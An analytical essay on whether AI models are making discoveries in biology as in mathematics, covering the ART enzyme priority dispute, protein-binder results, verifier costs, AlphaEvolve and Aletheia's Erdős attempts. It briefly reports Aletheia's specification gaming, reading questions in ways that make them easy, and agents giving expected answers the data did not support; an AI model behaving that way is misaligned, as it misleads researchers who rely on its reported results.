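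Mestre told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding". He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he could not prove it. He thinks information about his research may have reached the model in training, or Anthropic's scientists may have brought more knowledge and direction to the search than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. He finds the second explanation more plausible.

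Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the ART system. It also said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its molecular biology team has no access to those conversations. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that no established evidence shows Anthropic used Mestre's unpublished work.

How much credit Claude deserves depends on the answer. If Claude had trained on Mestre's drafts, it may partly have remembered something from them. If Anthropic's biologists already had an idea of where to look, they deserve part of the credit. If neither is true, Claude found on its own something that another group took much longer to work out, although that group was also studying the system in more depth.

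There is some evidence that the agent noticed the repeats itself. Yoon and colleagues report that the session transcripts show it recognising them in the raw DNA, which they attribute to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This explains how the agent saw the pattern once it had the sequence, but it explains less well why the agents took an interest in that group of enzymes. The evidence also comes from the company whose claim is in dispute.

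Whether the pattern is real is a separate question from who found it first. Anyone can count the repeats in public databases, and an enzyme in a test tube behaves the same way whoever thought of testing it. If anything, Mestre's account makes the finding more secure, because it means that another group had seen the same system in the data. Mestre may well have been first, but he had not published, so other biologists learned of the repeats from Anthropic. The finding therefore still qualifies as a discovery under METR's definition, which requires an advance in public knowledge.

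The dispute could hurt the companies by making scientists less willing to use their models. Mestre is winding down the projects he ran with Claude and moving to other models. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular bioscientist at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks many scientists may now hesitate to put unpublished results into such tools.

### Size, novelty and autonomy

None of the three cases is yet a large discovery, whereas the Jacobian counterexample settled a decades-old question. Robin and Co-Scientist produced ideas for treating dry macular degeneration and attacking MYC, but neither has yet become a treatment. ART raises a new question about what the system is for, rather than answering an old one.

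Outside scientists mostly regarded ART as a promising start. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called it "genuinely intriguing", while Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota said the results don't demonstrate gene editing or explain the mechanism. Bonnie Berger, who leads a computational biology group at MIT, said researchers find interesting patterns in sequences fairly often and the bottleneck is working out what the patterns do, according to TecnoAndroid's *Claude scopre un enzima simile a CRISPR*.

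Scientists discovered CRISPR in 1987, took about twenty years to understand how it worked, and needed nearly two more decades to get a drug from it. Nobody could have judged its importance fairly in the first year. ART might be important too, but most odd sequences do not become the basis of a medicine, and there is not yet enough evidence to know which kind ART is.

ART is new, but less so than the headlines suggested. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* explains that a 2021 study in the *Journal of Virology* had already described a reverse transcriptase of this kind in a giant phage, along with the non-coding DNA next to it. Claude also recognised the repeats in that DNA, connected them with the neighbouring gene and proposed that the three parts form a family of systems. Robin proposed a new use for a known class of drug. Co-Scientist's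 proposal for MYC may be the most surprising of the three, at least to the people who received it, but a system can easily produce surprising ideas if nobody has to test them.

The scientists who commented on ART disagreed about how autonomous it was. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London saw "a real shift", because the system received a broad direction and had to judge for itself what was interesting. Finkelstein stressed the expertise of the people working with it. Peter Yoon, the paper's lead author, used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for CRISPR, and Finkelstein counts four of the six authors as senior molecular biologists. He thinks models excel at searching for a needle in a haystack when experts direct them.

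These two opinions are compatible. Claude decided which of 200,000 enzymes deserved attention, which gave it more independence in choosing a subject than Robin or Co-Scientist had. But experts chose where it searched, and they could judge whether what it found was valuable. In each case, the models worked alone only on existing papers and data. People supplied the question and did or arranged any experiments. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London expects this to last for some time, since he does not think robots are close to handling the fiddly one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct.

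### Whether biology is catching up

Protein design gives a more direct measure of progress. A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target, which is how many medicines work. Anthropic gave two Claude models a long prompt about designing binders for 15 targets and no further scientific guidance. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the designs. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 bound, with at least one success for 14 of the 15 targets. The success rate was between 23% and 35%, depending on how the models worked, compared with the 10% to 15% that Anthropic gives as typical.

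In one of the best results, 40% of one model's designs against a protein called RBX1 succeeded, compared with 3.7% for entrants in an earlier design competition. There were also failures that nobody can explain well. Mythos Preview, generally the stronger of the two models, designed no working binder for TNFα, an important target in inflammatory disease, but Opus 4.8 designed several. None of the 90 designs for a bacterial protein with a smooth surface had a confirmed effect.

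Many of the targets behind these figures were standard benchmarks with published solutions, although Anthropic required original designs and included two newer targets. Claude used specialised protein-design programs built by other people, and a great deal of computing power. Binding is also only the first step towards a drug, and small proteins of this kind are not a standard type of medicine. Still, the task used to take specialists weeks or months, and Claude did it well with little help. In October Anthropic followed this work with a report on binders against scorpion toxins.

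This is good evidence that general-purpose models can do useful work in biology, but weaker evidence that biology is following mathematics with a delay of a year or two. A laboratory can test whether a protein binds and get a fairly clear answer, and Ginkgo's robots could measure the yield of the protein recipes that an OpenAI model proposed. One would also expect success on such tasks if ease of checking were what mattered most.

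Amodei's "exponential trend" is even harder to support. Showing such a trend requires a series of comparable results over time, but biology has only a handful of results, of different kinds. The binder campaign could become the first point in such a series if Anthropic repeated it on the same targets with later models. No one can yet tell whether the 2026 findings are the start of an exponential trend or a few successes in the parts of biology that best suit the models.

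Anthropic wants Claude to run drug development from beginning to end, for every type of drug, which is more ambitious than its evidence supports. It also says that many aspects of speeding up that process have more to do with policy and operational bottlenecks than with scientific ability. If that is right, patients might wait years to see a difference even if models catch up with the best biologists.

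## The view that cheap verifiers are what is missing

Claude's success with protein binders fits the view that cheap verifiers are the main thing biology lacks. The AI researcher Jason Wei gave the best-known version of this view in 2025 with his "verifier's law", which holds that AI is easier to train on a task when answers are easier to check. He also predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to check.

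Wei names five conditions that make training easier. The table uses them to compare a Lean proof, a cell assay like the one for ripasudil, and a clinical trial. The scores are rough because assays and trials vary widely.

| Wei's condition | Lean proof | Cell assay | Clinical trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good answer is | Yes, once people agree on the formal statement | Partly: a clear reading may mean little for patients | Mostly, if the trial fixes its outcome in advance |
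| Speed: a check takes seconds | Usually seconds or minutes | No, often days | No, often years |
| Scale: many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes, up to the laboratory's capacity | Hardly |
| Low noise: the result tracks quality closely | Yes, for the formal statement | Moderately | Yes, if the trial is large enough |
| Continuous reward: results rank the answers | No, a proof passes or fails | Yes | Partly |

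Biology does worst on the speed of verification. Wei thinks speed matters because a neural network learns most when it can make many updates, each based on a clear signal. He says this is why progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

The cell assay meets the fifth condition, a graded score, better than Lean does. It can show that one drug clears twice as much waste as another, whereas Lean rejects a proof with one missing step just as it rejects nonsense. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, recommends giving partial credit because the search then converges faster. Wei says that most benchmarks don't grade individual answers either, but that averaging yes-or-no results over many problems produces a graded score. Mathematics is ahead without graded scores from Lean, so the fifth condition probably matters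 less than the others.

Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that nearly all the popular ones meet the first four conditions. But he also says that benchmarks failing those conditions would be hard to popularize. The benchmark record therefore contains few tasks that are hard to check, so it can't show that AI does badly on them.

The prediction is also hard to refute, because it covers only tasks that are possible to solve. For example, anyone can check the two prime factors of a 600-digit number by multiplying them. If AI never finds such factors, Wei can say that no practical method exists.

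### The training version and the run-time version

People who blame the lack of verifiers often conflate two claims. The *training version* is that models are weak in biology because developers could not reward them for good biology. At $1,000 a test, one pass through a training set the size of Tulu 3's would cost about $30 million, and training usually needs several attempts at each problem. The *run-time version* is that models already propose good biological ideas, but nobody can sort them from the bad ones quickly enough.

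According to the training version, the lack of a verifier in training has limited the models themselves. Someone who accepts this version can therefore agree that models have poor scientific judgement, so evidence that models reason badly about biology counts against the run-time version but not the training version. If someone invented a cheap, reliable test for drugs tomorrow, the run-time version implies that existing models could start making discoveries with it immediately, while the training version implies that developers would first have to train new models against it.

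Mathematics provides the best case for the training version. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof by reinforcement learning on a million problems translated into Lean, according to *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025). AlphaProof and a geometry system together solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, although they took much longer than the contest allows.

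Cornelio and colleagues argue that the natural sciences can't use this method, because they have no agreed axioms from which a program could check a claim. Quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity, for example, are inconsistent with each other. Translating an informal problem into formal language can also introduce errors unless a person checks the result. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that biology will get a verifier like Lean, but it doesn't rule out other kinds, since a laboratory needs no axioms to measure whether a protein binds.

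Some findings about RLVR cast doubt on the training version of this view. Cornelio and colleagues cite studies in which models improved on benchmarks even when training rewarded answers at random or penalised correct ones. The gains depended on the starting model. If a model can improve without accurate rewards, RLVR may partly bring out abilities the model had already learned from text, and there is plenty of text about biology. It is unclear whether this applies to frontier models.

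Cornelio and colleagues also argue for something like the run-time version. They say scientists used to derive a few hypotheses from theory and test them. Models now produce hypotheses in bulk, but experts still evaluate them slowly by hand, so discovery doesn't speed up. Co-Scientist's untested strategies for MYC fit this description.

The run-time version is hard to test, because a set of unsorted ideas looks much the same whether or not it contains any good ones. To show that the models already have good ideas in biology, someone would have to sort the good ideas from the bad, which is impractical if the run-time version is right.

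### A worked example

How much a costly check matters depends on how often the proposals are right. Some invented figures show by how much.

Suppose that one candidate drug in 1,000 works. An assay passes 80% of the drugs that work and 5% of those that do not, and each test costs $1,000. The chance that a candidate both works and passes is 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008, so finding one working drug takes 1 ÷ 0.0008 = 1,250 tests on average, which cost $1.25 million. About 62 drugs that do not work also pass, so only one of the roughly 63 positives is a working drug.

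Now suppose one attempted proof in 1,000 is right and a perfect check costs one cent. The search takes about 1,000 attempts and $10 of checking, and the proof that passes is correct. The price of a test accounts for nearly all of the gap between $10 and $1.25 million. The drugs that the assay misses increase the number of candidates to test by only a quarter.

The 62 false positives in the drug search may be cheap to remove. If the assay's errors are random, retesting the 63 positives leaves about three false ones, and after a third round about 80% of the remaining positives are real. The extra rounds cost under $70,000, although they raise the chance of losing the real drug. Repetition doesn't help if the errors are systematic. A drug that works on cells in a dish but not in patients will pass the same assay every time, and only a different, usually more expensive test will show that it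 fails in patients.

If the assay stays as it is but one candidate in ten works, finding a working drug takes 12.5 tests and costs $12,500. Out of every 1,000 candidates, 80 working drugs and 45 useless ones pass, so 64% of the positives are real. The search costs a hundredth of what it did, even though the assay is no faster, cheaper or more accurate.

Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, a theoretical paper on AI discovery, give a formula that explains why. When checking costs far more than generating, and right answers are rare, the expected number of new finds is roughly

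(B / τ) × r × M.

B is the budget and τ (tau) is the amount of it used to check one candidate. The verifier accepts a fraction r of the right candidates, and M is the chance that a candidate is both right and new. Doubling M has the same effect as halving τ, so better proposals can substitute for checks that use less of the budget.

Better proposals also raise the share of positives that are real, which a cheaper assay would not. Cutting the assay's price to $10 would save as much money as the better proposals did, but still only one positive in 63 would be real. Raising that share to 64% with the original proposals would require an assay that wrongly accepts about 0.045% of useless drugs instead of 5%.

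The expense of testing ideas is therefore not enough to explain why models have made few discoveries in biology. Testing has always been expensive for human biologists too, and they manage by testing a small number of carefully chosen ideas. The run-time version also depends on the assumption that few of the models' ideas are good. But the fewer good ideas there are among them, the harder it is to say that the models are already good at biology and lack only a way to sort their ideas.

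The success rate also varies a lot by task. More than a quarter of Anthropic's binder designs worked, so even at $1,000 a test, finding a working binder would cost less than $4,000 on average. No comparable figure exists for hypotheses about the cause of a disease.

### AlphaEvolve as guess-and-check

AlphaEvolve is a clear example of run-time search with a cheap verifier. The user writes a problem statement, a simple starting program and an evaluation function, which is code that scores any proposed solution. The system then repeats a cycle:

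1. It picks earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt, along with their scores.
2. A language model proposes changes to the code. A small, fast Gemini model supplies many proposals, and a larger one supplies fewer but better ones.
3. The evaluation function runs the new program and scores it, often starting with easy tests so that bad programs fail early.
4. Promising programs go into the database for later rounds.

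*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) tried this on more than 50 open mathematical problems where the goal is to find an object with the best possible value of some property. The system matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting since Volker Strassen's method of 1969. The language model can make any number of bad suggestions, because the evaluation function rejects them.

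Comparing AlphaEvolve with FunSearch, Google DeepMind's earlier system, suggests that better proposals can make up for slower checks in practice too. FunSearch used small language models, took millions of samples and needed a check that finished within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve uses stronger models and needs only thousands of samples, so it can use checks that take around 100 hours of computing. Its results improved as the underlying models did. The two systems also differ in other ways, such as how much code they can change at once, so stronger models may not account for all of the improvement over FunSearch.

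Even in mathematics, a verifier that takes almost no computing power to run may still take a great deal of skilled work to write. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians used AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions.

AlphaEvolve has also contributed to biology, but on a computing problem. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, reports that the system improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. A computer can score such a program against known sequences. The better data may help researchers find disease-causing mutations, but AlphaEvolve did not find any itself.

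This pattern fits the view that verifiers are what is missing. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that systems like AlphaEvolve can work only in fields with evaluators, and that complex biology and clinical medicine often lack "cheap, clear, low-noise" evaluators. Novikov and colleagues say that tasks requiring manual experiments are out of scope.

AlphaEvolve always runs with a verifier, however, so it can't show how much verifiers matter compared with other factors. Its successes show that a capable model with a good scoring function can make some discoveries, but not that a missing scoring function is the main obstacle elsewhere. Progress on most public optimisation records did not speed up in 2026, even though they are easy to score.

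### Aletheia and the 700 Erdős problems

Aletheia's verifier is cheap to run but unreliable, which makes it more like a cell assay than like Lean. Between 2 and 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on the 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. The results are out of date because later models have done better, but they include a careful count of wrong answers.

The team could not have checked answers to all 700 problems by hand. Aletheia's own verifier narrowed them to 212. Mathematicians then read those, mostly outside their own specialities, and passed 27 on to experts. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report that 12 of the 212 were too ambiguous to grade. The other 200 came out as follows:

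| Verdict | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but for a question Erdős did not intend | 50 | 25% |
| Correct and useful | 13 | 6.5% |

Eight of the 13 useful answers turned out not to be discoveries, because the literature already contained solutions. The other five seemed new, though Feng and colleagues later counted only four. *From Solvers to Research* warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, since the 13 include solutions found in the literature and some of the 700 problems were not really open.

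Aletheia did much better on easier problems. About 96% of the answers it chose to return were right on olympiad-style problems, compared with 31.5% that were technically correct on the Erdős problems. The worked example predicts a fall like this, because when right answers are rarer, a larger share of the answers a verifier accepts are wrong, even if the verifier is no worse. The verifier may also have been worse at spotting errors in harder proofs, and Google DeepMind did not use exactly the same underlying model each time. These figures don't show how much each factor contributed to the fall.

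The experiment is encouraging for the run-time version in one way. The output contained some correct answers to open problems, and an easily run but fallible check reduced the reading enough for people to find them. Any correct answers among the other 488 would have gone unnoticed.

The 50 technically correct answers show a different weakness. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't and mostly gets everything else wrong*, the researchers regard these answers as specification gaming, in which a model interprets a question in a way that makes it easy. Feng and colleagues also explain many cases more innocently, saying that nobody had told Aletheia about the definitions used on Bloom's website. In one case Aletheia correctly solved a fairly difficult problem exactly as Erdős had published it, but outside experts then explained that Erdős had worded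 it wrongly.

Lean would have accepted a valid proof of any of these misread statements. It also would not have helped the team check whether solutions were already in the literature, which was the longest part of the work. The team at one point counted nine new autonomous solutions, but further searching reduced the count to five.

Quick partial checks can also help outside pure mathematics. In a related project on gravitational radiation from cosmic strings, which are hypothetical defects in space, a model proposed formulas and wrote programs to test them numerically. The Decoder reports that these tests eliminated over 80% of roughly 600 candidates early on. The problem still required only calculation, so no one had to wait for an experiment.

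### What happens when false positives feed back

A verifier's mistakes can do further damage if developers train the next model on whatever it accepts. *NOVA* studies a loop in which a model generates candidates, a verifier accepts some, and the model retrains on the accepted ones. Using r and M as before, the share of newly accepted candidates that are wrong is approximately

δU / (rM + δU),

where U is the chance that a candidate is wrong and δ (delta) is the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong one. The figures for the drug search with one working candidate in 1,000 give 98%, which matches 62 false positives out of 63.

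As the loop uses up the easy discoveries, M falls. If δ and U stay about the same, false positives make up a growing share of what the verifier accepts. They stay at half or less only if δ is at most rM / U, which is 0.08% in the drug example. This limit shrinks as M does, so a verifier that was good enough for the first discoveries can become inadequate for later ones. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap.

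Retraining can make this worse. In the simplest case they consider, every accepted candidate becomes more likely to appear in the next round, whether it is right or wrong. If an accepted false positive keeps this advantage over a right answer that nobody has found, the right answer's probability relative to the false one's shrinks exponentially from round to round. With some probability, the loop never finds the right answer, however long it runs.

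Pulling the model back towards a fixed starting distribution in every round prevents this, much as the penalty for drifting does in RLVR. The model can then still produce the right answer, provided the starting distribution gave it some chance. The false positives also stay in the collection.

These results depend on several assumptions:

- The model draws its candidates independently within each round, and the verifier's errors are independent too.
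- Right answers are rare enough that the same one seldom appears twice in a round.
- Two error rates describe the verifier completely, which leaves out delays and correlated mistakes.
- Discoveries are separate items waiting to be found, so new concepts and new kinds of measurement don't count.

Avestimehr and colleagues call the framework stylised and acknowledge most of these limits. The assumption that errors are independent is especially doubtful in biology, where an assay may be wrong about a whole family of compounds for the same reason.

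M also does not have to fall. It depends on the model as well as on how many discoveries remain, so a better model can raise it, and Avestimehr and colleagues show that expert guidance can too. The contamination trap is a danger for a loop that runs on its own with a fixed verifier, but in biology in 2026, people chose the questions and companies released stronger models every few months.

A noisy assay can still be useful for training. Training a model on the assay in the worked example would reward right candidates 80% of the time and wrong ones 5% of the time. The rewards would still favour right candidates on average, so random errors would mainly slow learning. Systematic errors are more dangerous because the model could learn to propose the kinds of wrong candidates that the assay passes. *NOVA* therefore gives a reason to worry about training on laboratory results, but it can't show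 how often such training would fail.

### Proofs that people checked by reading

Experts checked several of the most celebrated AI proofs by reading them, which is a difficulty for the view that mathematics is ahead because its results can be verified with little effort. They did so for OpenAI's unit-distance disproof and for the First Proof challenge, in which a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's solutions, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

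One reply is that an expert reader is also a verifier, and costs little compared with a clinical trial. A complete proof contains everything needed to check it, so a reader needs only knowledge and time. Checking a hypothesis about a drug requires evidence that the hypothesis doesn't contain and that a reader can't supply by thinking harder. This difference between mathematics and biology would exist even if nobody had ever written proof-checking software.

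But the reply conflicts with much of verifier's law. Expert reading takes far longer than a few seconds, and there are too few experts to read many proofs at once. Their judgments also contain some noise, since a majority vote suggests that the assessors did not always agree. If slow, scarce and fallible readers count as a cheap verifier, supporters need to say in advance what would not count as one. Otherwise they can call any field easy to check once AI has succeeded in it.

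Another reply is that developers could have trained the models on problems with checkable answers, and the models could then have used the same skills to write proofs that no machine checks. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) describes a project on the equations of a plasma in which Gemini wrote a proof in ordinary mathematical language. Claude then used that proof as the plan for about 10,000 lines of Lean while a mathematician supervised. Lean confirmed the result, but the main argument existed before Lean checked anything.

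This reply also creates a problem for the training version. If skills learned on checkable problems carry over to uncheckable proofs, they might also carry over to biology, and the training version is right only if they don't. Its supporters could say that a research proof uses the same kinds of steps as an exercise with a known answer, whereas choosing an experiment does not. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how far models generalise, which Wei's five conditions are not enough to establish.

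The worked example suggests a third reply, that reading proofs takes a lot of expert time but is practical when enough of them are correct. After an AI verifier had filtered out most of Aletheia's answers to the Erdős problems, about one in three of the proofs that mathematicians could grade was technically correct. If only one in 1,000 had been correct, mathematicians would have needed Lean much more.

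## The view that the models themselves fall short

Critics who blame the models have to explain why the same models did so well in mathematics. A weakness that hurt every subject equally would not make biology lag behind mathematics, so they must show why each supposed limit matters more in laboratory research than in proving theorems.

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that systems built on language models are useful collaborators, but that the way developers train and deploy them keeps them from running a whole investigation in the natural sciences. They make an exception for mathematics because its results are quick to check, which agrees with the view that verifiers are what is missing. But they also trace many failures to the models, and they doubt that larger models or better software around them will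 be enough.

Critics point to four limits. Models work within the question somebody gives them, they stick to their first hypothesis, training on people's preferences narrows the range of ideas the models produce, and their training text omits much of what laboratory scientists know.

### Working inside a given question

*Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) divides an ordinary task for a model into a problem, a way of representing it, a goal, a set of tools and an evaluator that scores the answer. People normally supply all five. The model can then search skilfully, but no search will find a variable that the representation leaves out. For example, if two explanations of why retinas degenerate predict the same result in a laboratory's usual assay, repeating the assay cannot separate them. Somebody has to realise that the measurement is the problem and choose a different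 one.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Large Discovery Models*. They use "exploration" for testing uncertain candidates that a system can already reach, and reserve "discovery" for bringing new kinds of candidate within reach. Both groups are building systems that they hope will do the latter, so they have an interest in describing current models as limited.

This limit matters less in mathematics because its famous open problems, such as the Jacobian conjecture, are already formulated. In the MYC case, by contrast, two biologists spent almost an hour correcting Co-Scientist's picture of the problem before they could get useful answers.

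*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions drawn from real research projects. Experts in four fields broke the projects into 43 recurring tasks, such as inferring a molecule's structure from its spectrum, and assembled 1,125 questions about them. The best model in each field scored 71% in biology, 60% in chemistry, 75% in materials science and 60% in physics. These questions were harder than those in GPQA-Diamond, a popular test of general science questions, on which GPT-5 scored 86%. But the models showed no special weakness in biology.

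The researchers also ran eight whole projects, in which a model proposed hypotheses, a simulation or other program scored them, and the model used the scores to propose more. In one project, three models searched 1.37 million metal compounds for the one whose electrons shift most easily in an electric field. All three found it within 100 suggestions, although no model had done well on questions about such compounds. By contrast, GPT-5 scored 85% on questions about planning how to synthesise a molecule, but when the models had to plan a complete route, they often proposed invalid steps and failed to beat older specialised programs.

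People supplied the space of hypotheses and the scoring rule in every project, so the study shows that models can search well within a problem that people have framed. It didn't test whether they would reject a badly framed one. It also tested only models from 2025 and earlier. Song and colleagues saw diminishing returns from larger models and longer reasoning. For example, raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from medium to high moved its biology score from 70% to 69%. But GPT-5 Pro, which cost twelve times as much, correctly answered nine of the 86 hardest questions that every other model got wrong. The diminishing returns may have been specific to that year's models.

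Bisht and colleagues also cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers, which found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers, while the range of topics scientists study shrinks by 4.6%. They think AI draws people towards questions that have plenty of data and answers that are easy to score. They may be right, but this is about what people choose to study when they have AI tools, so it is little evidence of whether a model could choose better.

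The best counterexample is ART. Anthropic's agents were told to look for unfamiliar genes, and one noticed a pattern of repeats that nobody had mentioned. This changed the question only slightly, and the account comes from the company that made the model. Still, people mostly ask models for answers, so there are few recorded attempts at reframing to judge by. Few human scientists reframe their field's questions either.

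### Holding to a first hypothesis

When a calculation contradicts a mathematical claim, one of them is wrong, and a careful check will usually find the error. A laboratory result that contradicts a hypothesis may instead come from a contaminated sample or a faulty instrument, so a model can more easily keep its hypothesis. Bisht and colleagues argue that training makes it likely to do so, because published papers mostly report hypotheses that held up. A model that learned science from these papers has seen few examples of a researcher giving up an idea.

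*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) tested this with more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. One task simulates a classic chemistry exercise, in which the agent identifies the metal ions in a solution by adding reagents, heating it and testing flame colours. The sample is limited, so careless experiments use it up. In the hardest version, with 15 or more possible ions, even the best agent scored below 60%.

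The researchers then labelled the steps in a sample of the agents' written reasoning as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, and traced the links between them. In 68% of these records, the agent obtained a result and went on without using it. In 71% it never updated a belief, and in just 26% it revised one because evidence had refuted it. Agents used several independent tests on one hypothesis in 7% of records.

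When Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents the first steps of an earlier successful run, the agents improved at routine work such as building a prediction program. On harder tasks, such as identifying ions, they improved only if they received almost the whole solution. In a statistical analysis, the language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, while the choice between two kinds of software around it accounted for 1.5%. The researchers conclude that developers will have to change how they train the models.

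The overall figure of 68% makes the problem look worse than it is. Agents ignored evidence in 82% of records on routine tasks, where they generally did best, and in 60% on tasks that required testing hypotheses. Ignoring a result must therefore often be harmless, perhaps because the agent was following a known procedure and the result was unsurprising. The study also had no comparison group of human chemists. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the records and was one of the models tested, although it agreed with human experts about 96% of the time on a sample of 25 records.

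The other two models were GPT-4o, from 2024, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B. All three are well behind the models that settled problems in mathematics in 2026. The limit might last, because stronger models succeeded more often but reasoned in much the same way as weaker ones. Three models are too few to show that this pattern will continue.

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (October 2026) tested agents built on Claude on data-analysis tasks with known answers, whose data had been altered. When the researchers removed the evidence for the right answer, the agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit, and some gave the expected answer after remarking that the data did not support it. When the researchers reversed the evidence, the agents followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. The experiment was small, with at most 18 tasks in a set and three runs of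 each.

Keeping the original answer is sometimes reasonable, since a biologist might also doubt data that contradicted a well-established result. But an agent that answers from background knowledge even when the data contradict it would be of little use on a new question, which background knowledge cannot answer.

Software that forces an agent to record its beliefs may help. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an ordinary planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on explicitly updating a belief. An agent whose protocol required it to go through hypotheses, tests, evidence and beliefs in order completed the whole cycle and tied each change of belief to a piece of evidence. Ríos-García and colleagues tried only two general-purpose kinds of software, so their 1.5% figure does not rule out a benefit from this kind. However, an agent could still record a mistaken update.

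Models also revise readily when a numerical score shows that they are wrong. In one of Song and colleagues' projects, models had to find the equations that govern a moving system. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 kept improving their equations over hundreds of rounds and ended with much smaller errors than a standard program for the task. This suggests that their main difficulty is recognising when an ambiguous result calls for a new hypothesis, and such results are common in biology.

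### A narrow range of ideas

After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further so that it more often gives the kinds of answers people prefer. Bisht and colleagues argue that the people rating the answers favour what is familiar, and they cite earlier work showing that this stage reduces the variety of a model's output. Adding a second agent to criticise and rank the ideas would not help much, because it can choose only among ideas that the first agent produced. It might even make matters worse, since *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reports that models' reviews focus on technical validity and emphasise novelty less than experts' reviews do.

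A narrow range of ideas is less of a problem in mathematics, where a checker can pick one good idea out of thousands of attempts. Laboratory tests are expensive, so the unusual idea has to appear among the first few.

Bisht and colleagues tested how similar the ideas are by giving 12 models from four companies the text of 50 papers on AI for materials science and 52 from the journal *PLOS Biology*. Each model wrote ten one-sentence hypotheses extending each paper. Software then turned each hypothesis into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how closely the lists matched, with 1 as the maximum. The table shows the average similarity between pairs of new hypotheses.

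| Hypotheses compared | Materials papers | Biology papers |
|---|---|---|
| Same paper, same model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Same paper, models from different companies | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |

Asking a different company's model therefore adds only a little variety. By another measure, ten hypotheses about a biology paper amounted to 2.6 distinct ideas when they came from one model and 3.1 when they came from ten models. Some of the models came out in 2026, so the result is fairly up to date.

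The experiment does not show that preference training is the cause, because it did not compare each model with a version from before that stage. Song and colleagues also found that models from different companies do well and badly on the same kinds of question, and often give the same wrong answers to the hardest ones. They attribute this to similar text in the earlier stage of training. The instructions may also have contributed, since the models had to base their hypothesis on a gap or open question in the paper, and most papers mention only a few. Ten biologists given the same instructions might have written similar sentences, but the experiment did not include a human comparison.

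### What the training text leaves out

An experienced chemist knows which published recipes need an unwritten adjustment and which results look too clean to be true. Papers do not record this *tacit knowledge*, and they also leave out most failed experiments. In an example from Bisht and colleagues, several laboratories searching for solid battery materials may have tried a family of compounds and abandoned it without publishing the failure. A model trained on every paper on the subject would still recommend those compounds.

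Gaps in the published record should do more harm in laboratory science than in mathematics. Mathematicians don't publish their failed attempts either, but a proof is complete without them, while a published experiment may leave out details that others need to repeat it.

There is good evidence from chemistry that failed experiments are informative. In a 2016 study that Bisht and colleagues cite, a machine-learning model trained on a laboratory's unpublished failures was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds. In another study, models trained on between 37,000 and 190,000 published reactions of each type could not usefully predict how well a reaction would work. Their errors were 15% or more, compared with about 5% for models trained on experiments that varied the conditions systematically. For one type of reaction, almost 45,000 of the 75,600 published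 examples used the same reagent. However, these were small specialised models, and a frontier model can learn from many other sources.

If models lack practical knowledge, their ideas should seem better before they are tried than after. Si and colleagues tested this in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025). In an earlier study, expert reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from had rated model-written research ideas as more novel than ideas by human experts. The model-based system generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. For the new study, 43 experts each carried out a randomly assigned idea, written by either the model or a human expert. Reviewers then scored the finished work. The table gives the changes in score reported in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

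| Measure | Model-written ideas | Expert-written ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before anyone carried out the ideas, the model-written ones scored higher on expected effectiveness, 6.00 to 4.83. Afterwards they scored lower, 4.13 to 4.78, but that difference was not statistically significant. The study therefore shows that the models' lead disappeared, but it is only weak evidence that their ideas were worse.

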